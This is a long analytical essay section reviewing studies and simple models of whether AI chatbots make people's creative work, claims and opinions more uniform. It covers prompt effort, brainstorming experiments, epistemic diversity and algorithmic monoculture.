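Detailed prompts take effort, and a user may reasonably decide that a better answer isn't worth that effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models this decision mathematically. Each user's preference, such as how formal an email should be, is a point on a line, and preferences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The AI has the distribution but not any individual user's preference. If the user doesn't state one, the best guess is the average, which is the default output.

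A user can describe their wish more or less precisely. Let *d* be the distance between the wish and the average, and let *v* be the weight that the AI still gives to the average after reading the prompt. A user who says nothing has a *v* of 1, and *v* approaches 0 as the description becomes exact. The user chooses *v* to minimize

*v*²*d*² + *v*(1 − *v*)*σ*² − (*λ*/2) × ln *v*

The first term is the error from being pulled towards the average, and the second is the error from an imprecise description. The third is the effort of writing the prompt, weighted by *λ*. This third term is zero for a user who says nothing and grows without limit as the description becomes exact.

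If a user has given no detail, adding a little reduces the total only if *d*² is greater than *σ*²/2 + *λ*/4. With Castro and colleagues' illustrative values (*σ* = 1 and *λ* = 1), users whose wishes lie within 0.87 standard deviations of the average do best by saying nothing. These users, about 61 percent of the population, all receive the same output, so at least 38 percent of pairs of users get an exact match, although no two people in the model want exactly the same thing. If *λ* doubles, the threshold rises to one standard deviation, and at least 47 percent of pairs match.

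People whose preferences are further from the average write more detailed prompts, and those with the most unusual preferences do the work themselves. The output differs most from what people wanted when they find the default barely good enough to accept.

Real chatbots don't return the same output every time. If two replies to the default request matched only half the time, the 38 percent would fall to about 19 percent. Castro and colleagues also expect randomness to weaken homogenization but not eliminate it. The model also has only one dimension of taste, and its users know in advance what the AI will produce. A real user who has never seen other people's replies may not realize how common the default is, and might then put in even less effort.

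The fourth premise is therefore most convincing for people who type a short request and keep the first reply. It is much weaker for people who describe what they need, especially if their circumstances differ. The number of users in each group is unknown, and the chat logs are not enough to determine it.

A service could reduce the user's effort by asking questions instead of waiting for detail. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model a chatbot that asks about some of a user's preferences and guesses the rest. Each question burdens the user as much as one wrong guess. Suppose a task has three open details, 90 percent of users want one version of all three, and 10 percent want the opposite. Guessing the majority's version gets an average of 0.3 details wrong, which is less of a burden than one question, so the chatbot does best on average by asking nothing and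 giving everyone the same output. With 30 open details, guessing would get an average of three wrong, and asking one question would be worthwhile.

Park and colleagues also applied the approach to a survey in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They tried to predict each person's two favorite kinds, counting each question as 0.3 of a wrong guess. Asking about four kinds gave the highest average benefit. When the calculation gave much more weight to the worst-served users, asking about all ten was best.

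## What happens to the variety of people's creative work

To test the fifth premise, that repetitive output narrows what people create, researchers have to look at the work people submit after choosing, editing and rejecting a model's output.

### A toy made from a brick and a fan

The nine toys with the same name came from experiments by Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung. According to the abstract in infoDOCKET's *Journal Article* (2024), some participants used GPT-3.5 for tasks such as choosing a gift for a teenager, making a toy and finding new uses for unused items, while others searched the web or worked without a tool. Each participant submitted one idea, and outside judges rated how original and how appropriate it was.

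On average, the judges rated ChatGPT users' ideas as more creative than those of either other group. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reran the analysis with the original data and code in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* and got the same main results. The gains ranged from 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations.

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) later compared these ideas with one another. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that 6 percent of the ideas from ChatGPT users were unique, compared with 100 percent of those from people who worked without it. Nine participants even kept the name the model suggested, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

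An idea stops being unique as soon as it overlaps with one other, so the 6 percent figure does not mean that two ChatGPT users had a 94 percent chance of matching. But the overlap went well beyond isolated pairs, since nearly all the ChatGPT toys clustered around one concept.

Meincke and colleagues reanalyzed five experiments and found that ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less varied in 37 of 45 comparisons. Those comparisons reuse ideas from the same five experiments, so they are much weaker evidence than 45 separate studies would be. One experiment showed no clear drop in variety. The researchers suggest that its task was so narrow that people had little room to differ even without ChatGPT. Such a narrow task would also limit how far *R* could rise above 1.

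Part of the overlap may come from the participants, because everyone in an experiment reads the same instructions and the ChatGPT users often sent similar prompts. People who bring their own problems to a chatbot would probably overlap less. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas were only a little more varied than GPT-3.5's and still much less varied than people's.

Other shared tools can have a similar effect. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* describes experiments in which people listed uses for everyday objects with or without Google. The researchers combined the lists of up to 40 people, and as these groups grew, those without Google had more distinct uses than those with it. In the toy experiment, however, people who searched the web produced the most unique concepts, so a search engine doesn't always narrow a group's ideas.

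### Stories and essays written with a model's help

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 writers in the United Kingdom to each write an eight-sentence story about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third worked alone, a third could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers could not copy and paste the ideas. Of those with access to GPT-4, 88 percent requested at least one idea.

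Six hundred readers then rated the stories without knowing which writers had received help. Access to one idea raised ratings of novelty by 5.4 percent and ratings of usefulness, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 3.7 percent. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent and usefulness ratings by 9.0 percent. Writers with low scores on a word test of creativity gained the most, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

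The stories also became slightly more alike. Doshi and Hauser scored each story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so each increase was about a tenth of that range. The difference between 0.87 and 0.72 is too small to show that having more ideas to choose from protects variety.

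This effect is much smaller than the one in the toy experiment, probably because the writers had to compose every sentence themselves. It could be even smaller outside this experiment, which used one fixed prompt to generate all the ideas for a given topic.

Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, describe two other early experiments. Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human feedback. Different authors' essays were more similar when they wrote with InstructGPT, and varied less in both vocabulary and content. This evidence from people's own writing supports the third premise, that tuning is responsible. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but that the group's ideas were more alike. The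 researchers attributed this to the model suggesting similar things to different users. Users who see only their own, longer lists have no reason to suspect this similarity.

*Generative AI and Creativity (2025)*, a review of experiments on people working with AI, combined six results on variety from 1,017 participants. On average, variety was 0.86 standard deviations lower with AI, though the true average reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.40 to 1.33. This is fairly strong evidence that variety falls, but six results are too few to explain why the effect was larger in some experiments than others. The experiments also used models that are several generations old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and InstructGPT).

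### Product ideas and student essays in 2026

Two studies from 2026 include newer models, but in most of their tests no person chose or edited the output. They therefore show what the models produce, and only indirectly what people would do with it.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 product ideas from business students with 200 from GPT-4. Every product had to appeal to college students and cost no more than $50. The students wrote their ideas in 2021, before chatbots were in common use, which makes them an unusually good baseline for what people write without AI.

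College-age raters put their chance of buying the students' products at 40 percent on average, compared with 46 percent for GPT-4's products, or 49 percent when its prompt included six successful ideas from earlier classes. But GPT-4's ideas were more alike. The average embedding similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for the students and 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-4's two sets. When a language model rephrased all 400 ideas, 80 to 90 percent of this gap in similarity remained, so differences in writing style explain little of it, unlike in the fitness ideas that Deng and colleagues studied.

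Some later models came much closer to the students in variety. The students' ideas scored 0.77 for variety (1 minus average similarity), and GPT-4 Turbo's scored 0.76. A pool drawn equally from four developers' models also scored 0.76, which was not significantly below the students' score. But OpenAI's o3-mini, released in 2025, scored only 0.50 because it kept proposing desk organizers.

These scores overstate the variety that separate users get. The models wrote their ideas in lists of 100, so they had to go beyond their most likely ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.68 with lists but 0.45 when each idea came from a separate session, as happens when people each ask a chatbot for one product idea.

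Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rewrite each of 1,375 student essays on two set topics under three prompts. The first prompt asked for an improved essay, the second gave instructions about structure, such as adding counterarguments, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way. GPT-5 then graded every version, and the average quality score rose from 2.7 to between 4.2 and 4.7 on a six-point scale. The table shows how the rewriting changed the variance of the grades for five features.

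| Feature | "Improve" | Instructions on structure | Free rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical connections | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The largest loss of variety was in logical connections, mostly because weak writing improved. Under the first prompt, grades for this feature rose from 2.1 to 4.1 out of 5 in the lowest-graded third of essays, and from 3.5 to 4.1 in the top third. Few teachers would want that variety back. The grades don't show whether two essays make the same argument, so the table doesn't count collisions.

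The rewritten essays kept some of the variety of the students' drafts. Their grades for structural originality had a standard deviation between 0.34 and 0.41, not far below the 0.49 of the originals. For essays that GPT-5-mini wrote from scratch, the standard deviation was only 0.11. Writing a draft before asking for help seems to preserve more of what makes a person's work different.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is beginning to appear. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* covers a study by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer that examined whether the help individuals get from generative AI tools has a downside for people collectively.

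### Cases in which variety held or rose

How people use a model can matter as much as whether they use one. *Partnering with Generative AI (2025)* reports an experiment in which participants each refined their own idea with a chatbot. The range of ideas narrowed when the chatbot made suggestions or led the process, but not in a mode based on questions. However, the measure compares each refined idea with the average of the group's initial ideas, so if everyone's idea moved in the same new direction, the group would appear more varied even if the ideas had become more alike.

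Terwiesch and colleagues found a related benefit from human direction. Asking GPT-4o for new solutions to problems that the students had identified raised variety from 0.68 to 0.74. Using random personas raised it to 0.76. Telling the model to make its ideas bolder lowered variety to 0.58, partly because many of the bolder products involved scents.

A model could also add variety to a population in which only some people use it. As with users who send different prompts, the overall match rate is an average over all pairs of people. For example, two users might match 20 percent of the time, two non-users 5 percent of the time, and a user and a non-user 1 percent of the time.

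| Share of people who use the model | *C* | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.050 | 20 |
| 20% | 0.043 | 23 |
| 50% | 0.068 | 15 |
| 80% | 0.133 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 5 |

With these invented figures, the first users make ideas more varied across the whole population, because the model's most common ideas differ from everyone else's. Variety drops below its original level once about 35 percent of people use the model. The initial rise occurs only if a user and a non-user have the same idea less often than two non-users do. A model that always gave people's most common answer, like one that always names an oak, would reduce variety from the first user on.

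Most of the experiments above compared a group in which everyone could use a model with one in which nobody could. They cover only the two ends of this table, but many professions and classrooms may be in the middle.

### Better ideas for each user, a narrower pool for everyone

Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person benefits from a choice that leaves the group worse off. A writer who uses GPT-4 gets a better-rated story, but the range of stories becomes slightly narrower, which mostly harms readers and other writers. If writers notice the benefit, more of them will use the model, and the range will shrink further.

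This argument is strongest when judges see each work on its own. In the story experiment, each reader saw only six stories, two on each topic, so they were unlikely to notice that a plot was common. A toy company that received nine Build-a-Breeze Castles would notice at once, and the nine inventors would be competing for a single contract. In a contest like that, much of the harm from repetition falls on the users themselves, so each has a reason to avoid it.

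Users can respond to that loss of variety only if they know about it. In the story experiment, writers with access to GPT-4 rated their own stories no more novel or useful than unaided writers rated theirs, although readers saw a difference. Mikeda suggests in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* that routine use of AI strengthens some mental skills, such as control over the surface of a text, but gives people too little support in judging originality. That would explain how users can be satisfied while their work becomes more alike, but the explanation still needs testing.

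Current evidence supports the fifth premise for people who do the same task and submit something close to what the model gave them. For people who write the work themselves, the loss of variety is real but small. The evidence for a gain in quality is equally strong, so advising people to avoid these models altogether would mean asking each of them to give up a benefit for the sake of variety they may never notice.

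### Whether later selection makes up for the loss

A company that collects product ideas will develop only a few of them, so it may not care how varied the rest are. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. GPT-4's ideas covered a narrower range of subjects than the students' ideas but varied about as much in quality. Of the 40 highest-rated ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and 5 from students.

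Much of the students' extra variety also came from products that few people wanted. Purchase intent for a student's idea fell by about 3 percentage points for each 0.1 of distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. Students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were above the median for both purchase intent and novelty. A firm looking for one cheap product to sell next year would lose little by asking only the model. A firm looking for something radically new should be less confident of that, because purchase intent is a poor guide to unfamiliar products.

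Choosing the top-rated ideas can also reduce variety. Students and GPT-4 each supplied half of the 400 ideas, so about 25 percent of all possible pairs were two GPT-4 ideas. Among the 40 top-rated ideas, 76 percent of pairs were two GPT-4 ideas. GPT-4's ideas resemble one another more than the students' do, so a committee that chose only by score would probably get a list less varied than the full pool.

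Variety therefore depends partly on when people compare ideas. A committee that sees the whole pool can discard duplicates and keep an unusual proposal. People who each pick the best item from a private list can't, so if a model gives them similar lists and they have similar taste, they will choose the same item and not find out until later.

Generating far more ideas before selecting helps somewhat. Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance was 0.55 with 100 model ideas to choose from and 0.48 with 1,000. Their conclusion that coverage almost reaches the human level seems too optimistic, because a distance of 0.48 means a similarity of 0.52, which is lower than the average similarity of 0.55 between two ideas that GPT-4o wrote in separate sessions. Even the closest of 1,000 model ideas was therefore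 probably a different product from the typical student idea.

### After people stop using the model

If working with a chatbot changes how people think, their ideas might stay similar even after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 university students in China. On the first day, everyone worked alone on two creative tasks. For the next five days, 31 of them used ChatGPT with GPT-4 while the other 30 continued without it. All of them worked alone again on days 7 and 30.

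The ChatGPT group's creativity ratings were higher than the control group's during the five days it had access, then fell back to about the same level. When participants listed unusual uses for an object, the embedding similarity of the ChatGPT group's ideas was on average 0.13 higher than the control group's during the access period. The gap was 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30. Liu and colleagues conclude that homogenization persists after people lose access, and they warn of similar effects on scientific research.

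The pattern is weaker than that conclusion suggests. A lasting effect should fade with time, but this gap doubled between day 7 and day 30. The area that the ideas covered on a two-dimensional map was the same for both groups on day 7, but about a third smaller for the former ChatGPT users on day 30. Each of these sessions used only one object for the task, which on day 30 was a sponge, so a few students with the same idea about sponges could have produced much of the difference.

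*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs (2024)* gives some independent support. Participants received a list of ideas from a model, a list of strategies for finding ideas, or no help, and later worked without assistance. Over the rounds, the variety of each person's ideas declined in both groups that had received help, but held steady or rose slightly in the group that had not.

Within the rounds with help, people given strategies produced more similar ideas than unaided people did, while those given ready-made ideas did not differ from the unaided group. A chatbot that teaches everyone the same approach to a problem might therefore make their work more alike, even if it never gives two of them the same answer.

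## What happens to the variety of knowledge and opinion

People also ask chatbots what is true and what to think. The fifth premise is harder to defend for these questions than for creative work, because a loss of variety in beliefs can be a benefit. If everyone who asks whether two medicines are safe together gets the same correct answer, fewer people will believe something false.

### When agreement is a benefit

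In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, a survey of research on varied output, Dhingra (2026) argues that the value of variety depends on the purpose of the task. Models should be consistent when the aim is accuracy or safety, and varied when the aim is to offer options or represent different groups fairly. One request can call for both. For example, a model asked about managing severe chronic pain should always give the same facts about drug interactions and dangerous doses, but also present a range of treatments.

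If a question has one right answer, a high collision probability is a sign of reliability, as long as the repeated answer is right. If it has several defensible answers, a model can be correct every time and still show people few of them. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When the researchers asked 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, the models named about 6 percent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

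A student who needs one proof loses nothing by getting Euclid's, but students in a class that relies on one model may never compare methods. Kirsten and colleagues compared the models' answers with reference lists, not with answers from people, who might also favor Einstein. Users can recover some of the missing variety by asking for several answers or for alternatives. Doing so produced more valid names from every model tested, but some models also gave many invalid ones. For Qwen 2.5, 71 percent of the names were invalid.

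Collision rates can be misleading on questions of value. Suppose every user who asks whether eating meat is wrong gets the same fair summary of four positions. *C* is then 1, even though each user has read four views. If the model instead argued for one of the four at random, *C* would drop to 0.25, and each user would read only one view. Which positions appear and how the model presents them matter more than the collision rate. Dhingra cites studies in which models' default answers tended to match the values of the United States and of English-speaking Protestant countries in Europe.

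### Eleven advisers or one model

Even when a question has one right answer, agreement does harm if the shared answer is wrong. Suppose eleven people settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Each follows a different adviser, and each adviser is right 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least six advisers are, which happens about 92 percent of the time.

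Now suppose all eleven ask one model that is also right 70 percent of the time and gives everyone the same answer. The majority is then right only 70 percent of the time. Each person is as well informed as before, but when the model is wrong, all eleven are wrong together and nobody is left to outvote the mistake. The table shows what happens when some of the eleven use the model and the rest consult independent advisers.

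| People who use the model | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 92% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 6 or more | 70% |

Once six people use the model, its answer decides the vote.

The best reply is that a model may be more accurate than the advisers it replaces. If it were right 95 percent of the time, both the group and each member would do better by trusting it. At 92 percent, the model would be as accurate as the majority of the eleven advisers. Independence also helps only if advisers are right more often than not. If each were right 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right only about 25 percent of the time.

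Human advisers are not fully independent either, since they may have read the same newspaper. But Deng and colleagues give a reason to expect advisers' mistakes to differ more than a model's replies do. They suggest that people's product ideas vary because each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, while training combines text from millions of people into one distribution. The same explanation seems reasonable for errors.

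Zollman (2010), cited by Kirsten and colleagues, argued that research communities can settle on an inferior theory if they converge too quickly. A model that gives everyone the answer best supported by today's evidence could contribute to this, even if that answer is the most sensible one for each person to believe.

### Why asking again is weak confirmation

Someone who doubts an answer may ask the same chatbot again in a fresh session. Suppose the first answer to a yes-or-no question has a 70 percent chance of being right. If an independent adviser who is right 70 percent of the time agrees with it, that chance rises to 84 percent (0.49 / 0.58). If the chatbot gives the same answer again, and it repeats right and wrong answers equally often, the chance stays at 70 percent.

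Repetition is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. If it repeated 95 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones, a matching second reply would raise the chance that the answer is right from 70 to 73 percent.

Liu examined this problem on the questions for which all ten of a model's replies fell into one group. A score based on agreement among the replies gave all these questions the same value, so it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A measure of uncertainty based on the model's token probabilities did slightly better. Given one right and one wrong answer, it was higher for the wrong one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

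Most chatbot users never see those probabilities. They can better check an answer against a source that is likely to have different errors, such as a textbook, a specialist or a calculation by hand. A competitor's chatbot may help less if different models tend to make the same errors, as they tend to name the same trees and use the same metaphors.

### Claims about the world compared with a web search

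In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims models make about a topic. They chose 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and figures from the history of 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay, and sent the prompts to 27 models. Another language model split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other.

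The researchers then calculated an effective number of claims as the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*), which gives rare claims more weight than 1/*C* does. They trimmed the models' samples to the same estimated completeness before comparing them, because small samples miss rare claims.

Every model made a narrower range of claims than the top 40 Google results for the topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the search results. Models that worked from memory averaged about 940, and giving them passages from web pages added about 660. Larger models made a narrower range of claims than smaller ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize more, so they have a narrower choice of what to write next.

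The range of claims grew over three years of releases in every model family except Qwen. This is evidence against the fear that each generation of models will be narrower than the last. It is compatible with the earlier finding that newer models' replies to the same prompt are about as similar as older models' replies. Wright and colleagues pooled replies to 200 differently worded prompts, so their figures show the range of claims a population of users might see, not how much two users' replies overlap.

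The search baseline may overstate the variety a typical searcher sees, because few people read 40 web pages on a topic. The count includes false claims, so a model could score higher by producing more of them. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that readers have to consider variety alongside accuracy.

Models can also cover claims made in English more broadly than claims made in local languages. For topics linked to particular countries, the researchers matched models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. In five of eight countries, the models reflected a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles, and no country showed the reverse. The prompts were in English, so people who ask in another language might get a different selection of claims.

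### AI use and the range of scientific topics

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

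To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper into an embedding. They drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the center of each batch to the paper furthest from it. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI, and the difference appeared in all six sciences. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many researchers work on the same popular problems without engaging with one another.

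Hao and colleagues describe the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study, but they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. Adding a narrow group of papers to a broad one doesn't make the whole collection narrower. Science would narrow only if AI drew researchers away from topics they would otherwise have studied. That may be happening, since the study found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish what AI adoption causes.

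The study is also weak evidence about chatbots. The most common methods in these papers included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which classify data and don't suggest research topics. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in the first years of generative AI but call that analysis preliminary.

AlphaFold, another AI tool, which predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, had the opposite effect. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) studied what happened after July 2021, when researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure grew by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on other proteins. Because the structures were released so suddenly, this is stronger evidence of causation than a comparison between scientists who chose to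 use AI and those who didn't. If AI concentrates research where data are plentiful, supplying the missing data may spread it out again.

### One algorithm behind many decisions

A related risk is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse even if it is more accurate than any of the human evaluators it replaces.

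An invented example shows how. Two firms each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. The firms choose in random order, each taking the applicant it ranks highest among those left. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the good applicant first 50 percent of the time, second 30 percent and last 20 percent, and the two evaluators err independently. A shared algorithm is slightly more accurate, at 52, 30 and 18 percent, but gives both firms the same ranking. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

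| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Own evaluator | 41.25% | 40.6% |
| Algorithm | 42.75% | 41.0% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does. But if both firms choose it, each has a 41 percent chance, slightly less than if both had kept their own evaluators. This is because the firm that hires second then relies on the same ranking, including its mistakes, instead of having a separate evaluator assess the applicants its competitor passed over.

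The loss in this example is tiny, and Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on how large such a loss can get in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They assume that each source of advice is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. Under this assumption, when no firm can gain by changing its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half the best total that any choice of sources could achieve.

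The proof compares the firms' actual choices with the best arrangement. If at least half of the best arrangement's value comes from candidates whom other firms hired earlier in the actual order, the actual hires include that value. Otherwise, the firms would together get at least half of the best arrangement's value by switching to the sources they use in it. No firm can gain by switching, so they must already be getting at least that much.

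Robert Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture is "not that bad". But a guarantee of half still allows serious losses, and it weakens if the sources of advice are systematically biased. Both results also apply only partly to beliefs, because firms compete for applicants, while any number of people can believe the same true answer. The closer parallel is a second opinion, which adds little if it comes from the same source as the first.

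Monoculture can also harm the people whom an algorithm judges. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term outcome homogenization for cases in which every decision-maker fails the same individuals. It measures this by dividing the observed rate of such cases by the rate expected if the decisions were unrelated. If two employers each reject 30 percent of applicants independently, 9 percent of applicants are rejected by both. If the employers use the same system, they reject the same 30 percent, and the ratio is 3.3.

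In experiments with credit and census records, Bommasani and colleagues found that models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records, even though the two groups had nearly identical error rates. Building several systems on one large pretrained model had mixed effects on how often they failed the same people. In a task with photographs of faces, systems trained from scratch did so more often than systems built on a shared model. The experiments used research datasets, so they don't show how often real employers or lenders reject the same people.

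### Whether models narrow language and reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) raise the broadest version of the worry in their opinion article *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*. They argue that chatbots make people more alike in how they write, what they believe and how they reason.

Sourati and colleagues' evidence is strongest for writing. When models polish people's posts, articles and essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to predict the writer's age, personality or politics from them. Sourati and colleagues point out that this polishing could also hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as missing words and simplified grammar. They concede that some standardization helps people communicate and can reduce prejudice against nonstandard dialects.

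The argument about reasoning is more speculative. Developers often have models work through problems in explicit steps, and Sourati and colleagues worry that this will discourage more intuitive or abstract ways of thinking. But the fact that models reason in steps doesn't show that users will start to do so, or that those who do will give up other methods.

Schools, books and search engines also spread uniform ideas, but Sourati and colleagues argue that people had to absorb what they learned from those sources and adapt it to what they already knew, whereas a chatbot supplies finished reasoning. This difference holds for someone who copies a reply into a report, but it is much smaller for someone who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then works through the exercises.

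### From repeated output to changed belief

Researchers have directly observed that models repeat claims and perspectives, and that writing with a model can change people's opinions, at least briefly. In an earlier version of their article, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote social media posts with a model set up to favor one side. The participants' posts reflected the model's slant, and their answers to a later survey moved in the same direction. A chatbot without a deliberate slant might have a weaker effect.

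A chatbot can shift people's opinions without making them less varied. Suppose three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. If a chatbot moves each of them up by one point, they end at 3, 6 and 9, as far apart as before. Their opinions converge only if the people furthest from the chatbot's position move the most, for example if the ratings become 3.5, 5 and 6.5. To detect convergence, researchers would have to compare the spread of opinions before and after people use the chatbot, not only the average.

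The closest evidence of convergence again comes from writing. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which Indian participants had a model's help in writing about subjects such as food. Their essays became more like those of American participants and lost references to local rituals and symbols. It is an inference that the writers' own views of their culture changed too.

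The claim that such changes last is also an inference. Sourati and colleagues list the lack of long-term studies among the open questions. The fifth premise therefore has much less support for beliefs than for creative work. A direct test would assign some people to use a chatbot for months and others to go without, then compare how much opinions varied within each group.

Sourati and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which people pick up models' habits, write that way, and so produce narrower text for training the next models. Each step is plausible, but nobody has observed the whole loop narrowing what a population believes. Wright and colleagues measured a growing range of claims, which suggests that, through 2025, any such loop was too weak to outweigh other improvements in the models.
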